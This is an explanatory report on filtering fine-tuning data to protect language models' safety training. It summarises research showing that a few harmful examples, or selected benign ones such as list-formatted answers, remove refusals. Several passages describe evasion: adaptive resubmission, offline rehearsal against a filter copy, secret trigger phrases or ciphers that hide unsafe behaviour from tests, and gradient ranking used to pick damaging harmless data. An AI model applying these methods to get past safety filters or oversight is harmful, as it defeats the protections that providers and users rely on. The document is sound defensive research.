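# Accidental Safety Loss and Deliberate Attack as Threat Models for Fine-Tuning Data Filters

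## Fine-tuning data filters and the two threats they may face

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A firm that wants a model to summarise its support calls might collect a few thousand prompts, each paired with the response it wants. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make responses like these more likely. This costs far less than training a model from scratch.

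The model has usually already been through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and refusals, then rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. That second step is expensive, and companies do not repeat it each time someone fine-tunes the model. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, points out that companies are implicitly assuming the refusals will survive any later training.

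Safety erosion is a rise in a model's compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Researchers measure it by giving the model a list of harmful test requests and recording the share it fulfils, called the harmful compliance rate. If a model fulfilled 2 requests in 100 before fine-tuning and fulfils 30 in 100 afterwards, the rate has risen by 28 percentage points. Many papers call this rate the attack success rate, even in experiments without an attack. Harmful training examples erode safety, but harmless ones (called "benign" in the papers) can too.

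A data filter scores training examples or datasets and removes or rejects the risky ones before training. Whether that is enough depends on the threat, which may be an honest customer's carelessness or a malicious customer's attempt to remove the model's refusals. Filtering plausibly suits the first case and offers little protection in the second, but nobody can test this without first settling who runs the filter, what that party can check, and what would count as success.

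### From scores to decisions

A fine-tuning dataset D is a list of examples, each pairing a prompt x with a response y. The simplest filter computes a risk score s(x, y) for each example and keeps only those that score below a threshold t. The model is then trained on the remaining examples. Nearly all the difficulty is in designing the score. A filter that looks for toxic language may well find instructions for building a weapon, but *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that such filters miss harmless-looking examples that also erode safety.

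*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much safer the model would be if training skipped a given example. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model for every example, so the method approximates it using the model as it stands before fine-tuning. It computes the change in parameters that the example would cause and the direction of change that would raise a safety score. When the two point in opposite directions, the example gets a high risk score. The safety score is also a proxy. For a harmful prompt, it measures how much more strongly the model favours opening its response with "I", a typical start to a refusal, than with "Sure".

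In their procedure, the provider (the company that holds the model and trains it on customers' data) first fine-tunes the model on all the customer's data and tests the result. If the safety score reaches a tolerance τₛ, the customer gets that model and no data is filtered. Otherwise, the provider guesses a threshold from the distribution of risk scores, drops the examples above it, and trains again from the original model. It then checks the new model's safety against τₛ and its performance on the customer's task against a second tolerance, τᵤ. The provider lowers the threshold if the model is still unsafe, or raises it if the model has become bad at the task, and tries again. If no model meets both tolerances after a set number of rounds, the provider rejects the request.

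Other filters remove a fixed fraction of the data. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a different filter with the same name, ranks all examples by risk and removes the top fraction ρ. This avoids the problem of choosing a threshold, but the fraction removed doesn't depend on how much of the dataset is harmful. If ρ is 10%, the filter removes a tenth of a dataset with no harmful examples, and only a tenth of one that is half harmful. An honest developer therefore loses some good examples, and an attacker who knows ρ can include more harmful examples than the filter will remove.

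A check can also assess the dataset as a whole. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a rejection message that gives two grounds, one of which is that the file contains "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's policies. The customer insists that the data is clean. If it is, the rejection was a false positive. A check's false positive rate is the share of acceptable examples, datasets or jobs that it flags.

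### Who runs the filter

The developer is the person or organisation that chooses the fine-tuning data. Some developers work with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train. They run the filter themselves, on data whose history they can investigate, and they can switch it off, so the filter protects only people who want the protection. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) write in *Do as I do (Safely)* that once the weights are public, nobody can prevent malicious actors from training them on harmful data.

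Other developers use a hosted fine-tuning service, where they upload data and the provider does the training. The customer never holds the weights and can only send prompts to the finished model. The provider can therefore filter the data without the customer's agreement and test the model before granting access. In the setup used by Eiras and colleagues, the provider sees the final dataset but not how the customer made it. The provider also cannot see the customer's motive. A file of unusually obedient answers might come from a start-up that wants a brisk assistant, or from someone who hopes the obedience will spread to other requests.

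### Accident and attack

A threat model is a statement of who or what may cause harm, and with what knowledge, access and aims. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one it may be impossible to disprove the defence's claims by experiment. It calls for a threat model even when the defence is not motivated by security. This is relevant to fine-tuning data filters because one of the two threats, accidental safety loss, involves no attacker.

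Accidental erosion is a loss of safety that the person fine-tuning the model does not want. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, imagine a developer who builds a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original model's refusals and takes no precautions of their own. This developer wants a model that does its task well. They may know nothing about the filter and have no reason to study it. If the filter rejects their data, they can try again, but they will be trying to remove whatever triggered it, which serves the filter's purpose. They also have every reason to cooperate with the provider by saying where the data came from, allowing it to mix in examples of refusals, and reporting a model that misbehaves.

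A deliberate attack is fine-tuning intended to produce harmful behaviour. The attacker needs the data to pass the filter, and Eiras and colleagues add that an attacker may also want decent performance on an ordinary task so that the job looks normal. Any cooperation the attacker offers is part of the same disguise. Attackers vary in how much they know, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge of the task and its data, of the training configuration, and of the defences. If a filter's code is published, it would be rash to assume that the attacker does not know how it works. Retries also help the attacker, because each rejection gives a hint about what to change. An attacker who changes the data in response to the filter is called an adaptive attacker. Qi and colleagues expected a cat-and-mouse game of this kind,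 in which better moderation leads to subtler datasets.

Papers on defences often treat the two threats as one. Hu and colleagues write of users who include harmful content "intentionally or inadvertently", and Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same phrase in *Antibody*, a defence that changes the training procedure. Both then test on ordinary task data with a set proportion of known harmful examples mixed in. This imitates a contaminated dataset fairly well but an attacker poorly, because a person whose plainly harmful examples keep getting caught will stop sending them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the neighbouring field of models that predict how an environment will change, gives a rule that would also apply here: a test of one fixed attack against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can try again.

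In third-party poisoning, an outsider plants harmful data in an honest developer's dataset, and the developer unknowingly trains on it. Li and colleagues argue that this is possible because organisations collect instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source communities and struggle to vet it.

### Two standards of adequacy

Suppose the filter processes D and the model is fine-tuned on the data that remain. Let h(D, Q) be the resulting model's harmful compliance rate on a set of test prompts Q, and let h₀(Q) be the original model's rate on the same prompts. Let u(D) be the resulting model's performance on the developer's task, and v(D) the performance it would have had with no filter. If the filter rejects D outright, the developer keeps the original model, so h(D, Q) = h₀(Q).

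Against accidents, an adequate filter satisfies two conditions, for datasets D drawn from P:

E[h(D, Q) − h₀(Q)] ≤ ε

E[v(D) − u(D)] ≤ δ

Here P is the distribution of datasets that honest developers typically bring, E is the average over that distribution, and ε and δ are small tolerances that somebody has to choose. The expected rise in harmful compliance must be small, and filtering must reduce task performance only slightly. The second condition rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everybody. It also accounts for false positives, since a wrongly rejected developer loses the whole benefit of fine-tuning.

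Against attack, the condition is

max h(D, R) ≤ φ

where the maximum runs over every dataset D that the attacker can submit and every set of prompts R that the attacker might then use. The worst result has to be small, and good results elsewhere do not offset it.

The ceiling φ comes from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which sets out formal conditions for models that resist harmful training. The paper suggests, as one option, setting φ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. It also distinguishes strong resistance, where no amount of training pushes the model past φ, from weak resistance, where doing so takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. The framework concerns hardened models more than filters, but if it is applied to a filter, the budget becomes the number of datasets the attacker can get the provider to judge.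 Two further conditions are that the model stays useful and that people can still train it on harmless tasks. The second is optional for protection, but the paper warns that without it, people with innocent purposes would press to undo the defence. A filter that rejected most honest customers would presumably face the same pressure.

The attacker's own prompts R replace the standard test prompts Q because a model can look safe on Q and still be unsafe. Someone can train it to refuse ordinary harmful requests but comply when a request contains a secret phrase or is written in a cipher. Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude these cases by assuming that the safety test is accurate and leaving aside attacks that get around it. This assumption matters little for accidents, since an honest dataset is unlikely to contain a secret phrase by chance, but it is a serious limitation against an attacker,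 who can add one deliberately.

A filter that is good enough for honest developers can still fail against an attacker. Suppose a filter works perfectly on 999 of 1,000 kinds of dataset and fails on one, where harmful compliance rises by 80 percentage points. If honest developers submit all the kinds equally often, the average rise is 0.08 points, which almost anyone would accept. An attacker who finds the kind that fails will submit only that kind, so the average rise across the attacker's datasets is 80 points.

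### What repeated attempts do to a miss rate

Nobody can try every possible dataset, so in practice people fall back on catch rates. Say a filter stops 95% of attempted attacks, and say that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that all of n attempts fail is 0.95^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^n

If a filter misses 5% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting through at least once in one attempt, about 51% in 14, and about 90% in 45. Cutting the miss rate to 1% raises the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance to 69, which is an improvement only if each attempt takes money or effort.

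Here, an attempt means a whole dataset. A filter that misses 5% of harmful *examples* may be much weaker than one that misses 5% of attempts, because an upload of 1,000 harmful examples would leave about 50 in the training data on the first try.

The formula treats attempts as independent, an idealisation that can overstate or understate the danger. A deterministic filter will reject the same file all 45 times, and will probably also reject a version with a few words changed. The formula therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who makes few or no changes between attempts. An adaptive attacker may do much better than the formula predicts, because their chance of success grows as they learn. If that chance starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points after every rejection, the cumulative chance of success passes 50% on the fifth attempt instead of the fourteenth. An attacker who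 has a copy of the filter can test files privately for as long as they like, so the provider sees only one submission, which passes. Once a method works, it will tend to keep working until the provider notices.

Limits on accounts and retries restrict n, the number of attempts an attacker can make. With three submissions per account, one account gives an attacker about a 14% chance under the independent model, and 45 attempts take 15 accounts. Identity checks, fees and waiting times make each account harder to obtain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging safeguards for AI assistants in roughly this way, by estimating how much effort evasion takes and how much misuse that effort would discourage. Attackers who can rehearse offline avoid most of these obstacles, though they still have to get a real job through the filter.

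Some features that make a service pleasant for honest customers also raise n. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check on customers' training data for several OpenAI models. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the whole job fails and Microsoft does not charge for it. The customer receives a message that names the categories of harm and asks them to fix the data and try again. This helps a developer whose data has a few bad rows, but it also gives an attacker a free hint.

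The bluntest limit on fine-tuning is to stop accepting jobs. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, from May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on its self-serve platform could no longer start, and from January 6, 2027, active existing customers will be unable to create new jobs.

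## The 2023 experiments with harmful and harmless training data

In 2023 Qi and colleagues tested accidental safety loss and deliberate attack on the same models, with the same measure of harm. One model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could train on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Both are long obsolete, and the scores apply to them and to OpenAI's service as they were in 2023. But later researchers have kept using the same datasets, so the scores are a useful baseline.

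### How the researchers measured harm

The test consisted of 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. The researchers took the categories, such as malware, fraud and physical harm, from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), using the policy, the request and a scoring guide. The harmful compliance rate in these experiments is the share of responses that scored 5, so it excludes vague or useless answers from a model that has stopped refusing.

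Four of the researchers checked the judge by scoring 400 responses themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 for separating harmful responses from harmless ones, but 0.54 on the full five-point scale. Judging errors therefore cannot explain a jump from 2% to 90%, but they could explain a gap of a few points between two models.

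Each dataset had its own system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request), which the researchers used both before and after training. This is why GPT-3.5 Turbo starts at 1.8% in one experiment and 5.5% in another.

### Ten harmful examples, or 50,000 harmless ones

Qi and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning models on explicitly harmful requests and responses from a public dataset, which the AI company Anthropic had collected while probing models for weaknesses. None of these examples overlapped with the test. Each model was trained for five passes through the data (epochs). Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful compliance rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than 20 cents. Llama-2 processed all ten examples in a single batch before each parameter update, so the five passes produced only five updates, which raised its rate from 0.3% to 50.0%.

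To imitate an honest developer, the researchers used general-purpose datasets that many people had already used to train models. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions with responses written by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. LLaVA-Instruct pairs instructions with images, and the researchers used it to turn Llama-2 into a model that accepts pictures. To represent a developer who takes no precautions, they removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, so the published versions might have done slightly less damage. They then trained each model on the harmless data for one epoch.

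| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

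The results with harmful data suggest that a filter that judges examples one at a time would have to catch nearly all the harmful ones. A filter that caught 95% of them would miss 50 in an upload of 1,000 harmful examples, and fine-tuning on 50 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.0%. The missed examples may be milder than average, but such a filter would probably still have failed.

The attacked model also remained useful. On MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell only from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples. Training on Alpaca instead lowered it to 6.68.

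Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety much less per example, but a developer who does it doesn't know that anything is wrong. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with nearly a third of the harmful requests. The damage was uneven. Safety was consistently among the weakest for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a developer who spot-checked a few requests about violence could easily have missed the problem. Qi and colleagues thought it was unclear whether anyone would be liable under the law at the time if such a model caused harm.

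The training settings also made a large difference. With the officially recommended learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128, Llama-2's harmfulness rate was 16.1% after training on Alpaca. Reducing the batch size to 16 raised the rate to 23.6%, and also increasing the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ raised it to 46.4%. The data were the same each time, so a filter that inspects only the data would have produced the same result for all three jobs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after training on Alpaca was lower after five epochs (23.0%) than after one (31.8%). The researchers suspected that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests too.

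*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also found an effect of learning rate, with harmfulness after training on selected harmless examples climbing to a plateau at rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Someone who trains an open-weight model can choose the learning rate and other training settings freely. On OpenAI's service in 2023, customers could set only the number of epochs, and OpenAI set the rest.

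### What the filters caught

Qi and colleagues ran several moderation tools on their 100 explicitly harmful examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 instructions and 21 responses. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google, flagged 4 instructions and 17 responses, and the open-source tool Detoxify flagged 6 and 27. These tools mainly detect toxic or explicit language, which a politely worded guide to committing fraud may not contain.

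OpenAI's own screening of fine-tuning data flagged none of the 100 examples. The researchers guessed that OpenAI had made this screening much less likely to flag data than the public tool. The GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score, so a provider in 2023 could have caught this attack if it had been willing to have GPT-4 read every customer's data.

A catch rate measured on harmful examples does not measure how often a judge wrongly flags harmless ones. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples, it would flag 500 of the 50,000 in Alpaca, and a service that rejected any file with a flagged example would turn away nearly everyone with a large dataset, including honest customers.

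Better detection of harmful content would also leave two gaps. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with another small dataset in which none of these tools, including the GPT-4 judge, flagged anything. The developer who fine-tunes on Alpaca has no harmful content to remove, so protecting that developer requires a way to find the harmless examples that make the model less safe, or a defence other than filtering.

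### Mixing in safety examples

One such defence is to add data instead of removing it. Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal, into GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data. With 100 harmful examples and no safety examples, the harmful compliance rate was 91.8%. Adding 10 safety examples lowered it to 72.1%, adding 50 to 26.4%, and adding 100 to 23.0%. For Alpaca, the rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 safety examples and 19.7% with 500, then rose to 22.1% with 1,000. On a test of 330 requests, the last two figures differ by 8 requests, which may well be noise.

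Neither model returned to its starting rate, which was 1.8% and 5.5% respectively. The researchers found this unsurprising, because the model only had written refusals to imitate and did not repeat the reward step of its safety training. The rest of the data presumably also works against the refusals. In the harmful mix, every refusal competes with an example of compliance, and in the Alpaca mix, 500 refusals make up only about 1% of the data. But if dilution were the whole explanation, 1,000 refusals should have worked better than 500, and they did not.

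Mixing in refusals removed three quarters of the harmful compliance in the attack case, but only a little over a third in the accidental case, where the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca. The first figure overstates the protection against attack, because the researchers added refusals to a fixed harmful dataset, which an adaptive attacker would have changed. Even with the fixed dataset, the model still complied with 76 of the 330 requests, far above any ceiling based on the original model. The Alpaca result is also inadequate if the standard is a small average rise, since harmful compliance was still 14 percentage points higher than before fine-tuning.

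Like a filter, this defence binds an attacker only when a provider runs the training.

Later work supports mixing in safety data but suggests that the protection is fragile. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that stand-in safety data can limit the loss of safety. In the *AsFT* (2025) experiments, however, two defences that rely on added data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmful output rose rapidly outside it. A provider that mixes in refusals therefore also has to control the training settings.

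### Honest and malicious customers with the same task

Alpaca and Dolly train a model to follow many kinds of instructions, but many customers want a model for a narrower task, such as solving maths problems or answering multiple-choice questions. In *Mimicking User Data*, an earlier version of *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) studied whether honest customers with such tasks would damage a model's safety by accident, and whether malicious customers could do so on purpose with data that still looked innocent.

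The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on seven public question-and-answer datasets, covering true-or-false questions, school maths, sentence completion and multiple choice. They then tested it on two sets of harmful prompts. The original model complied with none of the first set and 19% of the second. Training on data in the usual format for each task, as an honest customer's would be, caused no accidental loss of safety in these tests. The model still complied with none of the first set, and with 14% to 18% of the second.

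This conflicts with the 2023 results only if we expect all harmless data to have the same effect. Eiras and colleagues suggest that general instruction data makes a model put following instructions ahead of safety, and that question-and-answer data may not do so because its structure is so different. If this is right, a customer's risk of accidental safety loss depends heavily on what they are building. A company training a general assistant would face a higher risk than one training a model to mark maths homework.

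The malicious customers' data did much more damage. Eiras and colleagues altered the same datasets, and for six of the seven, the most damaging version raised compliance on the first set of prompts from 0% to between 34% and 84%. The exception was BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the worst result was 23%. In most cases the models still performed better on the original task than they had before fine-tuning, so a provider checking task performance would have seen nothing unusual. The newer Llama-3 8B was also vulnerable. On the one dataset the researchers tried with it, compliance stayed at 0% after honest training but reached 65% after training on the worst malicious version.

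OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any altered dataset and up to 0.14% in the honest ones, so a provider could hardly have used the flags to tell them apart. The tool did flag 70% of the explicitly harmful dataset from 2023, far more than Qi and colleagues had reported, perhaps because OpenAI had since improved it or because the two teams counted differently. But on these tasks, a content filter would have let malicious customers through without helping the honest ones, who didn't need it.

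A filter that checked the structure of the data instead of its content might have done better, since Eiras and colleagues say that their altered datasets would be fairly easy to detect that way. An adaptive attacker could then look for a less conspicuous structure.

The researchers also proposed a new way of mixing in safety examples, in which a second language model rewrites each example to match the format and style of the customer's data while keeping the refusal. They hoped the fine-tuned model would practise refusing in the same setting in which it learns the new task. They compared this with adding ordinary safety examples and with adding only the 100 longest ones, using three of the datasets and a mixing rate of 50%. Only the rewritten examples brought compliance on the first set of prompts close to 0% and kept it below the original 19% on the second, for both honest and malicious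 data. In tests on one dataset, rewritten examples at a mixing rate of 1% often worked better than ordinary ones at 50%.

Task performance fell slightly, and the provider may have to rewrite the whole safety dataset for each customer. At the 50% rate, the rewritten examples also tended to produce the most refusals of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. Still, the result was much better than in 2023, and it suggests that the style of the added refusals matters at least as much as their number. The malicious datasets were again fixed in advance, so the experiment did not test the defense against an adaptive attacker.

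### Whether newer models still lose safety by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data could still make small open-weight models much less safe in 2025. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on versions of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related examples. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which affect things like the order of the training examples. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, compliance rose substantially for both models on both datasets, but it varied a good deal between runs. After four epochs on Dolly, one Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, although only the seed differed. A five-point improvement from a defence in a single run may therefore be due entirely to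 chance.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the damage comes from the content of the data or from further training itself. They had the Llama model write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on those answers. Harmful compliance was only slightly above the original level, and far below the level after training on the datasets' own answers. The damage evidently came from the content or format of the datasets' answers. This is encouraging for data filters, because a filter can only help if the damage depends on which examples the developer uses.

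The same researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same data through OpenAI's service, and harmful compliance fell. Two years earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful compliance had risen by 26 points on Alpaca and 19 on Dolly. The training log showed that OpenAI now tested the fine-tuned model against its usage policies before letting the customer use it, and the company may have added other protections that customers cannot see. An outsider cannot tell whether the improvement came from the model itself or from protections in the service.

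Much of the damage in the open-weight experiments may come from poor training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly and got a harmful compliance rate of 16.0%, counting any response without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. A better learning rate, batch size and number of epochs cut this to 4.6% without making the model less capable. The same approach cut the rate from 63.5% to 13.3% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3. They lowered the rates further by keeping a running average of the parameters during training, which stops the model from moving too abruptly away from the original.

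An honest developer can get these large improvements without a filter, though finding good settings takes trial and error. But on a harder test, in which the requests use tricks to get around refusals, Qwen2.5-3B still complied 66.7% of the time with the better settings. The choice of data also mattered. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-2 complied with none of the harmful requests after training on 15,000 examples from Orca, another general instruction dataset.

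Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before. The two 8-billion-parameter models were roughly back where they started. Qwen3-4B became safer on most tasks, and its harmfulness rate fell from a high 27% to 8.5% after training on school maths.

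Some of the apparent changes were measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, the model that judged the responses, labelled many of these letters unsafe. This probably accounts for much of Qwen3-4B's jump to 49% after training on a multiple-choice science dataset. Results also depended on the test. After training on school maths, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. Results from 2023 had already hinted at this. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2's rate was 16.1% on Qi and colleagues' main test but only 5.2% on a public set of harmful requests, which used a cruder method of judging. A developer who runs one test with one automatic judge may therefore wrongly conclude that training made a model less safe, or that it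 did not.

Accidental erosion also occurs beyond the smallest models. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes fine-tuning that was meant to make models harder to trick into giving harmful answers but made them easier to trick. The effect persisted in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B and was strongest in the Gemma models, which suggests that model family matters more than size. The largest open-weight model in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that providers now sell.

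## Ranking harmless examples by how much safety they cost

A developer who fine-tunes on Alpaca has no harmful examples to remove, but some of the harmless ones may weaken the model's safety much more than others. If so, a filter could drop the worst of them and keep the rest. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) proposes ranking the examples by an estimate of how far training on each one would push the model towards complying with harmful requests.

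### How the score works

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For an example z, the loss ℓ(z; θ) is high when a model with parameters θ gives the example's response a low probability. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step on z therefore moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

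θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here η is the learning rate. Now take another example, z′, which pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer. The developer never trains on z′, but the model's loss on it changes anyway, because the parameters have moved. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss as roughly the old loss plus the slope times the distance moved:

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ⟨∇ℓ(z′; θ), θ′ − θ⟩

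The angle brackets denote an inner product: multiply two lists entry by entry, then add up the results. Substituting −η ∇ℓ(z; θ) for θ′ − θ gives

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩

A training step on a harmless example z lowers the loss on a harmful example z′ by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of their gradients. When the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely. This can happen even when the two examples cover different subjects; for example, one of the top-ranked examples in Dolly explains how to brew tea.

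He and colleagues write g(z) for the gradient after rescaling it to a length of 1, because the raw gradients favoured short responses. They compute it from only the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of the response, which usually reveal whether a model is refusing. They then average the gradients of ten harmful examples to get g_harm, and the gradients of the same requests with safe responses to get g_safe. The score is the difference between two similarities:

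s(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

A high score means that training on z should make harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. In a toy model with only two parameters, g_harm might be (1, 0) and g_safe might be (0, 1).

| Example | Gradient | Similarity to harmful | Similarity to safe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
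| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.8 | −1.4 |

Example A is the most similar to the harmful direction, but it also reinforces refusals, so the two effects nearly cancel. Example B is slightly less similar, but it also weakens refusals, so it scores highest.

The subtraction made a large difference. When the researchers ranked Alpaca by similarity to harmful examples alone, the 100 lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage than the 100 highest, with harmful compliance rates of 53.1% and 46.6%. On Dolly the lowest-ranked examples did far more damage, at 47.9% compared with 4.9% for the highest. The researchers suspected that the one-sided score was missing a factor, which could be the effect on refusals. In the toy model, an example with gradient (−0.6, −0.8) looks safe if we compare it only with harmful answers, but it also makes refusals less likely.

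Even the two-sided score is an approximation, because it describes one small step on one example, starting from the original model. In the experiments, training took 25 steps on batches of 20 examples, and the parameters moved further from their starting point with each step.

He and colleagues also tried a simpler method that needs no gradients. It compares the model's internal representations of the examples (the list of numbers its final layer produces at the end of each response) and selects the harmless examples most similar to harmful ones.

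### What the ranking found in Alpaca and Dolly

The researchers used keywords to remove openly harmful and safety-related examples from both datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples, five times for each kind of set, and sent each fine-tuned model 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance. Before fine-tuning, the model's harmful compliance rate was 0%. The table gives averages for the gradient score, with standard deviations in brackets. It also includes GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, which the researchers tested in the same way.

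| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 highest-ranked | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) | 53.4% (4.0) |
| 100 random | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) | 41.0% (17.5) |
| 100 lowest-ranked | 3.8% (1.3) | 17.5% (12.0) | 19.4% (16.0) |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) | not reported |

On Alpaca, the 100 top-ranked examples did about as much damage as 100 explicitly harmful examples, which gave a rate of 65.8%, and the 100 lowest-ranked did less damage than a random set. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* confirmed the result for the top-ranked examples on the same model with a different set of requests. Average harmfulness, again on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.52 after training on the top-ranked Alpaca examples and 1.13 after training on random ones.

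On Dolly, the ranking worked only at the top end. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples ranked safest gave a rate of 17.5%, about twice that of a random set. The runs varied so much that chance could explain the gap, but the experiment gives a developer no reason to prefer Dolly's lowest-ranked examples to a random selection.

The GSM8K results count against the view that narrow tasks are safe. Eiras and colleagues found no accidental loss of safety from benign school-maths data, but in He and colleagues' study, 100 random GSM8K examples produced a rate of 41.0%. Some of the disagreement may be due to training, since He and colleagues went over a small set five times and Eiras and colleagues made a single pass. Choosing the lowest-ranked examples instead halved the rate. Accuracy on maths problems was 18.4% before training, 19.2% after training on those examples and 21.0% after training on random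 ones. He and colleagues regard the last two figures as similar, but fine-tuning improved accuracy so little that the difference may matter to a developer.

Of the 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples, 45 were requests for a list. When the researchers took their ten harmful examples from hate speech instead of illegal activities, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions. Fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen list examples gave a harmful compliance rate of 39.4%, and fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen maths examples gave 56.3%. Rewriting the responses in 100 random examples as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%.

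The last result is the most informative because only the format of the answers changed, while the questions stayed the same. He et al. conjecture that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model that has learned to begin with "1." may never produce the "I'm sorry" that starts a refusal.

### Dropping the top or keeping it

An honest developer can use the ranking to remove the examples that most weaken safety, but a malicious one can use the same ranking to select them. He et al. warned in their ethics statement that someone could use their method to find harmless data that breaks known safeguards.

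As a precaution, they tested only open-weight models that also exist in a version without safety training. They argued that the research therefore added no risk, presumably because anyone who wanted an unsafe model could start from that version. They also released only part of the harmful reference set with their code, and asked people who wanted the rest to contact them.

The first argument is convincing for the tested models. Someone who holds the weights gains little from selecting harmless examples, since openly harmful ones work just as well. Selecting them is more useful on a hosted service that screens content, which the argument does not cover. Withholding some of the reference examples is a small obstacle, because the method needs only ten.

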